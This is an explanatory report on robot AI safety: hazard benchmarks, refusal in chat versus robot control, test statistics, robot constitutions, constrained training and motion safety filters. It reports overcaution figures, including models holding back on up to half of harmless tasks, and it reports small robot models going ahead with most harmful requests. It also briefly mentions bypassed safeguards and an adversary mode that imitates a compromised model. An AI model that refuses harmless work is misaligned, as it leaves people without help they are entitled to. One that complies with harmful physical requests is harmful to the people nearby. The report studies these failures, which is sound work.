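In September 2025, a team at Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests of whether models notice physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, along with written rules for robots.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test built partly from injury reports by American hospitals, which include many accidents that a programmer would never think of. AI models turned the reports into 319 short written scenarios and 287 videos of five to ten seconds, and human raters supplied the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested has to name the likely injury, rate its severity, and say whether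 a proposed action would reduce the risk. A third part of the test pairs 164 images with rules about the robot's own limits. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with both, and the model must point only to objects within those limits.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on every task closer to a robot's work. The best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks from video than from written descriptions, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. When shown images, the models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

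The videos also tested timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury, and was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. π0.7 takes up to half a second to finish a block of commands, so if the estimate were 0.75 seconds too late, the robot would often act too late to prevent the injury.

Smaller models, the ones fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse. GPT-5 mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at naming the likely injury. Jindal and colleagues tested models from 2025. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, Google DeepMind added a new part to the benchmark, called ASIMOV-Agentic, when it introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

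In ASIMOV-2.0, the model answers questions about a scene but does not carry out tasks in it. Two other benchmarks have models carry out tasks in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench, which Yin, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, contains 750 tasks with ten kinds of hazard, some stated in the instruction and some hidden. The most cautious agent they tested rejected only about one in ten of the hazardous tasks described in detail.

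IS-Bench, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, has 161 household scenarios with 388 risks, and it checks when the robot deals with each risk. A robot that turns off the hob after laying a tea towel on it leaves the kitchen looking the same as one that turns it off first, so a test of only the final state would pass both. Agents based on GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 models often missed precautions like turning off the hob first. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but they then often failed to finish the task. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

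### How the models of 2026 score

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests current models on 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a series of frames from a job in progress. All the images come from AI-generated video. The model can proceed, refuse, ask a question, or proceed with precautions. In the tasks with a series of frames, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a human. It must also name the risk and give a sensible next step, and an answer counts as fully correct only if every part passes. GPT-5 marks the explanations, and it agreed with human experts on about 93% of a sample.

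The table lists results for single images first, then for series. "Accepts harm" is the share of harmful requests on which the model simply proceeded. "Overcautious" is the share of harmless tasks on which it did anything other than simply proceed.

| Model | Fully correct | Accepts harm | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 0.4% / 1.3% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
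| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3% / 57.4% | 0.0% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 40.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% / 52.8% | 0.0% / 2.5% | 47.0% / 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 40.8% / 37.0% | 0.0% / 2.5% | 75.4% / 52.6% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 35.8% / 7.8% | 25.2% / 25.3% | 1.5% / 35.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% / 9.6% | 24.8% / 83.5% | 26.1% / 1.8% |

The large general models almost never simply go ahead with a harmful request in this test. But the four from 2026 also hold back on roughly a quarter to a half of the harmless tasks, and they get the whole answer right only 50% to 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, does worse on both measures. The last two models in the table, small ones that their developers adapted for robots, accept far more harmful requests. RoboBrain2.0-7B goes ahead with more than four in five of those in the series.

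Recognising a danger is also easier than dealing with it. In the series tasks that required precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate precautions in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right kind of response and named the right risk. The marking is lenient, since an answer passes if it covers half of the necessary precautions.

A model can get some of the answers right without seeing the image. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on single images and still scored 32.3% when Cui and colleagues gave it only the written task. A model that picks up on hints in the wording would do worse with a real user who hasn't noticed the hazard and so doesn't hint at it.

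Cui and colleagues also show why a tester should never report refusals alone. After they trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, its rate of accepting harmful requests fell to zero, but it also held back on 71.9% of the harmless tasks in the series. An owner whose robot did this would soon look for a way to switch off its safety features.

### Why refusal in text may not carry over to action

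The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have bypassed the safeguards of robots controlled by language models. Even without an attacker, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may not refuse them when it controls a robot, for several reasons.

Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests mostly by using examples in which the wording reveals the harm. With a robot, the wording may be innocent and the danger may come from what is in the room. A text filter would not flag "Put the pan down here", for example, even if that spot is unsafe. If a planner directs a VLA, the VLA receives only the current step, which can look harmless even if the whole plan is harmful.

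A VLA's training also does little to teach it to refuse. It learns by imitating recordings in which the operator typically does what the instruction says, so it is trained on many examples of complying and few or none of declining. The original language model may have learned to write "I can't help with that", but a robot arm has no equivalent motion unless somebody trains one. Standing still might serve as a refusal, but it can be unsafe, for example when the robot is holding a hot pan.

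*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that refusal "does not survive robot control". The results from EmbodiSafety seem to conflict with this, since the best models there almost never simply went ahead with a harmful request. But in the series, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a response other than refusal for 20.3% of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 31.6%. The test also reminded the models that they could refuse by including "refuse" in a short list of options. The chatbots in the study by Azeem and colleagues likewise made fewer mistakes when the prompt asked whether a task was acceptable. A robot in someone's kitchen normally gets an instruction without such a reminder.

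A tester should run the model inside the software that will ship with the robot, with the same prompt and controls, and record what the robot does. Chat testing alone would not reveal that a model refuses a harmful request in chat but complies when running in the robot's software.

### Why a simulated pass may not carry over to hardware

A simulator includes only the dangers that its programmers put in. If simulated glasses can't break, a robot that grips them too hard passes the test. Liquids, cloth and human skin are difficult to model, and simulated people rarely behave as unpredictably as a toddler. Some simulators give the planner the hob's on/off state directly, whereas a real robot has to detect a small indicator light, possibly from behind.

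Generated pictures have a similar weakness. To keep their questions fair, Cui and colleagues discarded frames in which blur or another object hid something important, and Jindal and colleagues dropped scenes on which the human raters disagreed. These rules are sensible for a test, but they remove the situations in which a robot is most likely to miss a danger. A high score shows that a model can recognise hazards in plain view.

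*LEASH* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the gap, reporting that a check on the tasks given to a robot performed clearly worse on a physical robot than in simulation. A model could also do worse in simulation, for instance if it handles real images well but misreads crude graphics, so the tester can't tell which way the difference goes without trying both.

Hardware tests are too slow to replace simulation and are better used to check it. Testers can run the same few hundred scenes in simulation and on hardware, with dummies in place of people. If the robot fails in the same scenes, the thousands of other simulated results deserve more trust. Researchers are also improving the simulators. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites OopsieVerse, which registers damage to objects, and REALM, a simulated benchmark whose developers validated it against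 real robots.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a robot passes every trial. If it does harm with the same unknown probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three in statistics, a tester who sees no harm in 3,000 trials can say only that the rate of harm is probably below 0.1%. A household robot might make 50 decisions a day. At a rate of 0.1%, it would do something harmful about once every 20 days, and the test could not rule this out. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%.

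The rule gives an upper bound for each zero in the table above. The published percentages imply that the single-image part of EmbodiSafety contains about 280 harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of them, which supports the claim that its true acceptance rate is below about 1.1%. For the series, with about 80 such requests, the bound is nearly 4%.

Showing that failures are rare requires many trials. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a failure. If each trial takes five minutes, one physical robot running day and night would need more than 28 years to complete them.

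The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If a tester creates 3,000 scenes by making 100 small changes to each of 30 kitchens, and the robot's mistakes depend mainly on the kitchen, the scenes provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. A test without pets provides no evidence about how the robot will behave in homes with a dog.

### The same mistake in 100,000 robots

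When many robots run the same model, a situation that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too, which is called a correlated failure. A faulty software update could cause one, and so could a new packaging design that the model mistakes for food.

Consider 100,000 robots, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful act on any given day. The average for the fleet is

100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 harmful acts a day

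or about 36 a year. This average is the same whether or not the failures are linked, but the worst days are very different.

If the robots fail independently, at least one does harm on about 35 days a year, and nearly always only one. Two or more do harm on the same day less than twice a year, and three or more about once in 18 years. If the failures are perfectly correlated, almost every day passes without harm, but on the rare day when one robot does harm, all 100,000 do. Real fleets will be somewhere in between, because not every robot meets the same situation on the same day. The middle row of the table assumes a trigger that reaches one robot in a hundred.

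| How failures are linked | Average per day | Days with any harm | Harmful acts on such a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | About 1 in 10 | Nearly always 1 |
| Shared by 1% of the fleet | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 (every 27 years) | 1,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1 | 1 in a million (every 2,740 years) | 100,000 |

Hospitals can easily treat 36 injuries spread over a year, but a thousand in one day could overwhelm a city's emergency departments if the robots were all in the same area. A safety target that limits only the average number of injuries would not distinguish between the two fleets.

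Sharing a model also lets the developer correct a mistake in every robot with one update. But if failures were perfectly correlated, the developer would get no warning before the disaster. If they were independent, the developer would hear about the first injury within a couple of weeks and could start looking for the cause.

Correlated failures also undermine the rule of three. If 100,000 robots work for 30 days without harming anyone, the manufacturer might claim three million clean trials and a daily risk per robot below one in a million. That claim is correct if the robots fail independently. If they all fail together, the manufacturer has seen only 30 trials, and the bound on the daily chance that the whole fleet does harm is about 10%.

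## Specifying and training safe behaviour

A developer whose robot fails safety tests has to change the robot's behaviour. The easiest way is to add written rules to the model's prompt. Developers can also penalise unsafe behaviour during training, or alter a trained model's internal activity while it runs. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulators and question sets, and all three methods depend on someone knowing what safe behaviour would be.

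### Writing a constitution for a robot

In 2009 roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics into their machines because nobody knew how to program laws written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a developer puts at the start of a model's prompt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues had AI models write the rules, because people who start from general principles tend to miss unusual situations.

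One project generated safety rules for robots from video frames of robots and people doing everyday tasks in homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated several possible roles for the robot, wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for each role, and drafted rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The roles matter because picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler.

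Some of the benchmark's questions came from hospital injury reports, as in ASIMOV-2.0, but the rules in the constitutions that the team generated for its tests all came from images.

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. A model then removes any that the constitution already covers or that create an ethical conflict. Auto-amending improves the rules that remain. The model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats. Asimov's First Law, for example, forbids injuring a human, so a robot surgeon that followed it literally could not cut into a patient to save their life. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

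### How much the rules helped

In the first ASIMOV benchmark, a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation, and its answer is compared with human judgements. If the model has a constitution, it instead judges whether the instruction violates that constitution. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, drawn from edited images, injury scenarios and ethical dilemmas.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran each one in an adversary mode, which imitates a compromised model by prompting it to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly. The table shows how often the model's answers matched people's.

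| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person" (two lines), amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average across normal use and adversary mode. In normal use, the longest constitution in the table improved on having none by only about four percentage points, and the two-line "Good Person" constitution did slightly better. Long constitutions helped much more in adversary mode. A corrupted model has much less room to reinterpret a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" than one such as "be good". But the paper acknowledges that the comparison with no constitution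 is unfair in this mode, because without one the model had to say whether an instruction was desirable, and the adversary prompt reverses that judgement.

The best constitution is about 298,000 characters long, which slows the model down and is more than most people would read. A 32-rule list of about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%. Ten rounds of amendment, however, lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. On the injury questions alone, six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%, so rules derived from pictures also helped with dangers drawn from hospital records.

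The team also tested a constitution as a second check on a model that an attacker had already manipulated. A separate copy of Gemini with a suitable constitution caught all seven of the dangerous driving commands it was given. This is weak evidence, because a checker that missed a third of such commands would still catch all seven about 6% of the time. Gemini also caught all seven without a constitution when prompted to reason first and treat the situation as real. The results therefore support having a second check more than using a constitution for it.

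In a live video call, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and rejected the action when a hand was on the chopping board. In another call, it rejected cutting the banana because it classified bananas as fragile. One generated rule told the robot not to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit some healthcare settings. Sermanet and colleagues expect people to edit the rules for each place.

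These experiments tested how a general model judges instructions, but a VLA may not follow written rules at all. Many VLAs largely ignored their instructions in the altered LIBERO tasks, so a long preamble would probably not change their movements. For now, a constitution belongs in the planner or in a separate checker.

### Training with a budget for harm

Constrained training changes the model itself. Engineers assign a cost to unsafe behaviour and look for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a budget b:

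max E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ b

Trainers usually turn this into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

L = E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − b), with λ ≥ 0

The penalty weight λ is the amount subtracted from the training objective for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which goes up when the average cost is over its limit and down when it is under.

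Suppose there are two possible policies and b is 0.02. Policy A has a reward of 0.90 and a cost of 0.08, so it is over budget. Policy B is more careful, with a reward of 0.84 and a cost of 0.01. The term λb is the same for both, so B has the higher score when

0.84 − 0.01λ > 0.90 − 0.08λ

0.07λ > 0.06

λ > 0.857

A trainer who fixed the penalty weight λ at 0.5 would therefore get the unsafe policy, A, which scores 0.86 against B's 0.835 before adding λb. If the trainer instead lets λ rise for as long as A is over budget, λ will eventually exceed 0.86 and training will produce B.

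If the robot can switch between policies at random, however, it can do slightly better than B alone. Using A one time in seven and B the rest of the time has a cost of exactly 0.02 and earns a reward of about 0.849. The formula permits costs up to b whenever they improve performance, which is reasonable for scratched furniture but not for injuries.

### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained training to a mobile robot with an arm in simulated houses. The starting model, SPOC, had learned by imitation and chose among 20 preset actions, such as moving 20 cm. The robot had to find an object in a house, pick up an object in front of it, or do both ("fetching").

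Each violation counted as 1 point, whatever its severity. The robot committed a violation if it got stuck or kept colliding in a tight corner, hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, or disturbed fragile items near its target. It also committed one if it knocked down a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table, or touched dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

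The main baseline was FLaRe, which applies reinforcement learning to the same starting model but rewards only success at the task. Another version subtracted a fixed penalty for violations. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the average cost per attempt.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
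| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was about 84% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. The hazards in the training houses were important to this result. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model in plain single rooms without them, the safety cost of finding an object rose to 5.0 and the success rate fell to 64.5%.

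Training still allowed some violations, with the limit set at 20% of FLaRe's total, or about 2.3 per attempt at finding an object. The finished model averages nearly two violations when it looks for an object and eight when it fetches one. Many of these may be repeated bumps against the same wall, but the total doesn't distinguish a bump from a falling knife. None of the five hazards involves contact with a person.

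SafeVLA remained much safer than FLaRe when the task was impossible, with an average safety cost of 2.2 against 71.7. FLaRe kept colliding with things while making no progress. Recolouring the walls, floors and doors made SafeVLA less safe. Its safety cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8 for picking something up, and to 15.3 for fetching, from a baseline that the paper gives as 8.1 in one table and 9.0 in another.

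Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA on rules it had not been trained on. GPT-4 reviewed recordings of unsafe behaviour and suggested five new categories, such as hitting walls and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's cost on these was 0.5, against 11.1 for FLaRe. But the original rules covered at least 95% of the violations in each new category, so the test shows little about how the model would handle a rule unlike the original ones.

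The team then ran the trained model on a physical two-armed robot for one pick-up task and reported that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. They gave no success rate or cost, and they say extensive tests on physical robots are still needed.

### Rare injuries within an average budget

Suppose two robots have the same expected cost as policy B, 0.01 per task. One scratches a table in 1 task out of 100, and its owner assigns each scratch a cost of 1. The other seriously injures a person in 1 task out of 10,000, and each injury has a cost of 100. Both are within the budget of 0.02. If 100,000 robots of the second type each did 20 tasks a day, they would injure about 200 people every day.

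SafeVLA's scoring would make the result even worse, because it would count an injury and a scratch as 1 each. The robot that injures people would then appear a hundred times safer than the one that scratches tables. Zhang and colleagues chose equal scores as a simple baseline because severity depends on the setting, and propose adding severity weights later.

They also suggest limiting the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst cases. For the worst 0.1% of tasks, this average is 1 for the robot that scratches tables and 10 for the one that injures people, so a limit of 2 would rule out only the second robot. For the worst 1% of tasks, the average is 1 for both, so the same limit would allow both. The engineer has to choose what fraction of tasks to average over, and a smaller fraction requires more trials to measure.

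### Constrained training in 2026

Newer research tries to make the model act before a violation happens. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticise budgets on expected cost because they allow occasional serious violations and can make a robot too cautious everywhere else. They estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state:

V(s) = max over π of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

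The safety margin ℓ is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. γ is slightly below 1, so the distant future counts for less. V is the worst margin along the path under the best available policy. An arm swinging towards a glass too fast to stop has not yet hit anything, so its cost is zero, but V is already negative.

When the estimate indicates that a state is safe, ShieldVLA trains the model only to do its task. Otherwise, it trains the model only to return to safety. In their own comparisons across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's developers, Tayal and Nambi, report 57% lower safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

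The method also needs far less human labelling. A person only marks whether anything unsafe happened in each run, and a vision-language model rates every frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. The robot's training therefore depends on another model's judgement, which may overlook the same hazards. The default questions are all about obstacles, so they mainly teach action safety. Teaching the robot not to put a hot pan next to a toddler would require different questions. The estimate of V also averages over chance events, so it can still understate a rare disaster.

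Another problem is that a robot has to make mistakes to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses this by training a VLA inside a video model that predicts the future safety costs of an action. The training can only be as good as these predictions, which may be less reliable for accidents because they are rare in most robot video.

None of these methods guarantees that the robot's next movement will be safe. *VLSA* (2025) objects that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft goal and leaves the robot dependent on a model's probabilistic output. These are reasons to add a safety filter that checks commands while the robot moves.

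### Steering a model from the inside

A developer might also be able to find the part of a VLA that represents caution and turn it up. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this with speed and height. Their method uses the model's feed-forward layers, which compute

output = Σ aᵢ(x) vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed vector, and aᵢ(x) is a number that depends on the input x. The researchers worked out which words each vector makes more likely and picked groups of vectors associated with words such as "slow" or "up". They then set the aᵢ of those vectors to a fixed value while the model ran, without retraining it.

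This is surprising, because a VLA outputs only movements. But fewer than a quarter of the vectors had switched to representing actions during robot training, and many of the rest still corresponded to recognisable concepts. In simulation, boosting "fast" vectors in OpenVLA, an openly released VLA, made the arm move about 28% further on average than boosting "slow" ones, though there was almost no difference in the weakest comparison.

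The physical tests used a version of π0 and an industrial arm. In one, the arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket, with ten attempts per setting. Boosting "low" produced the lowest lifts, lower than adding the word "low" to the prompt. Boosting "high" made little difference, perhaps because the robot was already lifting the toy high. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the model's normal commands, while a computer recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. On the "slow" setting, the steered model predicted smaller movements, but the test can't show whether the robot would have finished its task under those commands.

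Häon and colleagues had first trained the model on 75 recordings with different lifting heights and 120 with different speeds. Steering brought out variation already in the data, so the tests don't show that it could produce caution that no operator had demonstrated. In all the tasks, a single arm picked things up and put them down. They also found that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks, and that a group of "slow" vectors can combine moving carefully with getting stuck. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a common technique for finding such concepts gives each model its own set of features, which makes similar concepts hard to compare across models. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search and the tests for each new model.

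Reading a model's internal state may be more useful than steering it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that the link between words and scene could be read from a VLA's internal activity more than 99% of the time, and concludes that the fault under study lay later, in the part that produces movement. If an investigator could tell in the same way whether a robot had registered a nearby toddler, they could distinguish a failure of perception from a bad choice.

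Research of this kind has barely begun. As late as October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reported no known earlier systematic study of how changes in wording affect a VLA's internal computation.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

People follow many unwritten physical norms. They pass scissors handle first, avoid reaching across someone's face, and wait for a person on crutches to get through a door. Someone writing rules for a robot will forget most of these norms, and a cost function that leaves one out won't penalize the robot for breaking it.

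Imitation can teach some unwritten norms, because a model trained on recordings of operators passing scissors handle first will tend to do the same. But a recording doesn't show why an operator did something. If the operator steered the robot around a rug where a dog was sleeping, one recording isn't enough to determine whether the dog was the reason or the route was chance. Many more recordings, with and without dogs, could resolve this. The recordings would also have to include people who are rarely in a robotics laboratory, such as toddlers and frail old people.

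More data won't settle which norms apply at a particular site. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a factory where robots should freeze when people come near and a hospital where they need to work close to people. The manager of each site has to tell the robot which rule to follow. People also disagree about some norms. In one of the live tests, the model objected to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing, and some people would agree. A larger survey would measure that disagreement more precisely but would not determine whose view the robot should adopt.

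### Facts the robot doesn't have

A robot can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on. The first three rules below are based on examples of common-sense safety from Sermanet and colleagues. The last is based on the wheelchair task that all four chatbots accepted in tests by Azeem and colleagues.

| Rule | Fact needed | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't point a knife at anyone | Where people are | More training data, another camera |
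| Don't put a soft toy on a hot stove | Whether the stove is hot | A heat sensor |
| Don't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy | Who has an allergy | The person, a relative or a medical record |
| Don't move a wheelchair without consent | Whether the user agreed | The user |

Training on more images would help with the knife, since the picture usually contains the necessary information and the model only has to learn to use it. It would help less with the stove, because a hot ceramic hob can look exactly like a cold one. It wouldn't help to identify a guest's allergy, which no camera can see. The robot has to ask about allergies, so a rule that requires asking is more useful there than more visual training.

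The robot's information must also be trustworthy. Sermanet and colleagues point out that no constitution can protect a robot that gets all its information from an attacker. If the attacker says a dangerous package is a cake and the robot cannot check, the robot can deliver it without breaking any rule.

### When the same movement is a rescue or an assault

A household robot that can give effective chest compressions must be able to injure people, because compressions push an adult's breastbone down by about five centimetres and often break ribs. A force limit low enough to prevent these injuries would therefore also prevent the robot from saving someone whose heart has stopped. But without such a limit, a person could assault a man they know is only asleep by shouting at the robot to push hard and fast on his chest, the same instruction a rescuer might give.

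In this case, the robot can mostly avoid having to judge the speaker's purpose by checking the man's condition. It could call out to him and look for breathing, and it should refuse if he responds, whatever the speaker intends. More data and better sensors could make those checks more reliable, but the robot could learn of a signed order refusing resuscitation only from a document or from somebody who knew about it.

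Many requests have no such condition to check. A cook and an attacker might ask for a kitchen knife in the same kitchen, with the same words and tone of voice. A VLA chooses its action from π(A | o), so the same observation o always gives the same action probabilities. If one such request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, a robot is wrong once if it always obeys and 99,999 times if it always refuses. More examples of the same kind would improve the developer's estimate of how rare attackers are but would not help the robot recognise one.

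Information from outside the scene could help. A court order might bar the speaker from the house, or the speaker might have threatened someone there the week before. A robot could take the threat into account only if it had recorded the conversation, and many families would not want it to store their arguments.

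## Limiting a robot's motion while it acts

A safety filter is software that checks each motor command and alters it if it would take the robot outside a defined safe region. It runs between the model and the motors, many times a second, and doesn't change the model. Control engineers worked out the mathematics before VLAs existed, for machines whose surroundings they could describe precisely. More recently, researchers have added these filters to VLAs, which have to work in kitchens and on cluttered tables. Much of the difficulty now is locating the objects around the robot.

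### How a filter slows a hand

An engineer first writes a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 0.1 m from a person. If d is the distance between them in metres, then

h = d − 0.1

It isn't enough to check that h is still positive, because a fast hand that is 0.11 m away cannot stop within a centimetre. The filter therefore limits how quickly h may fall:

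dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is the barrier condition, where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. If the robot always has an available command that satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

Most of the time the VLA's command already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it on. Otherwise the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command u that is closest to the model's:

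minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

A computer can solve this very quickly. The filter in *VLSA* takes about 0.36 milliseconds per command, less than 2% of the control cycle.

If the person stands still and the hand approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. With α = 2 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ 2(d − 0.1)

The limit on approach speed is 0.8 m/s at 0.5 m from the person and 0.2 m/s at 0.2 m. If the model commands 1 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s sideways from 0.5 m away, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.8 m/s and does not change the sideways speed. A hand that starts at 0.5 m and always approaches at the limit keeps slowing down. After one second it is about 0.15 m away, and it never quite reaches 0.1 m.

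If the person walks towards the robot at speed w, the limit drops to 2(d − 0.1) − w. For someone half a metre away walking at 1 m/s, the limit is −0.2 m/s, so the hand has to back away. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, point out that no filter can keep the required distance if an obstacle is so fast that the robot would have to move faster than it can.

A larger α lets the robot work faster near people but makes it brake later. *VLSA* uses α = 10 for objects on a table. At that value, the hand in the example could still approach at 0.8 m/s when it is 0.18 m away.

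### Wrong distances and late braking

The mathematics guarantees safety only for the distance the filter receives. If the sensor reads 0.5 m when the true distance is 0.3 m, the filter permits 0.8 m/s, twice the correct speed of 0.4 m/s. The table shows what happens if the sensor always overestimates the distance by 0.2 m.

| True distance | Correct limit | Limit the filter applies |
|---|---|---|
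| 0.5 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0 | 0.4 m/s |
| 0 (touching) | Back away at 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

With this error, the hand can still be moving at 0.2 m/s when it reaches the person, even though the filter calculates correctly every time.

The calculation also assumes that the hand changes speed instantly. A real arm keeps going for a delay T while the sensors, computer and motors respond, and then brakes at some deceleration a. To stop in time it needs

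vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d − 0.1

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², a robot hand moving at 0.8 m/s travels 0.16 m before it starts to brake and another 0.16 m while braking. If the person really was 0.5 m away, the hand stops with 0.18 m to spare. If the person was only 0.3 m away, the hand hits them at about 0.28 m/s.

Delay also restricts the choice of α. A hand that started at its speed limit and didn't slow down would use up the remaining gap in 1/α seconds, which is half a second for α = 2 and a tenth of a second for α = 10. The total delay has to be well below that. Since π0.7 can take up to half a second to execute a block of commands, a filter that checked only whole blocks would be too slow. Wilkinson and colleagues query their VLA 10 times a second but run the filter 150 times a second. However, the computer processes the filter's map only 40 times a second, so the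 filter may check commands against slightly old information.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, found that an outdated obstacle position weakened a safety filter much more than an inaccurate one with the same size of error. In simulation, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions when its model of an obstacle was misplaced by 25 mm, and 73% when it was misplaced by 50 mm. It kept only 28% when the obstacle itself moved by 50 mm and the filter continued to use the old position.

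### Contact with people and objects

A robot can't pick up a cup if it must avoid all contact to stay safe. Robots that work near people may also bump into them, and a care robot has to touch people to be useful. In these cases, engineers limit the force and pressure of contact instead of keeping the robot at a distance.

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It allows a robot to press steadily on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, but on the face with only 65. A brief bump to the chest may reach 280 newtons, because the person can recoil.

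The force of a bump depends on speed, mass and how much the body gives. In a simple model that treats the chest as a spring, the peak force is

F = v√(μk)

where k is the stiffness of the chest and μ combines the two moving masses. With the specification's values for the chest, 25 newtons per millimetre and 40 kg, and a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg, μ is 8 kg. A bump at 0.4 m/s then produces about 180 newtons, which is within the limit, and a bump at 0.8 m/s produces about 360, which is well over it. The sensor error in the earlier example could therefore turn a tolerable bump into one that exceeds the limit.

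Pressure needs its own limit, because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons spread over a padded palm of 50 cm² produces a pressure of 2 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through a 5 mm² screwdriver tip produces 2,000 newtons per square centimetre, which would pierce the skin. A force limit that is safe for an empty gripper is therefore unsafe once the robot picks up a tool, so the filter has to account for what the robot is holding.

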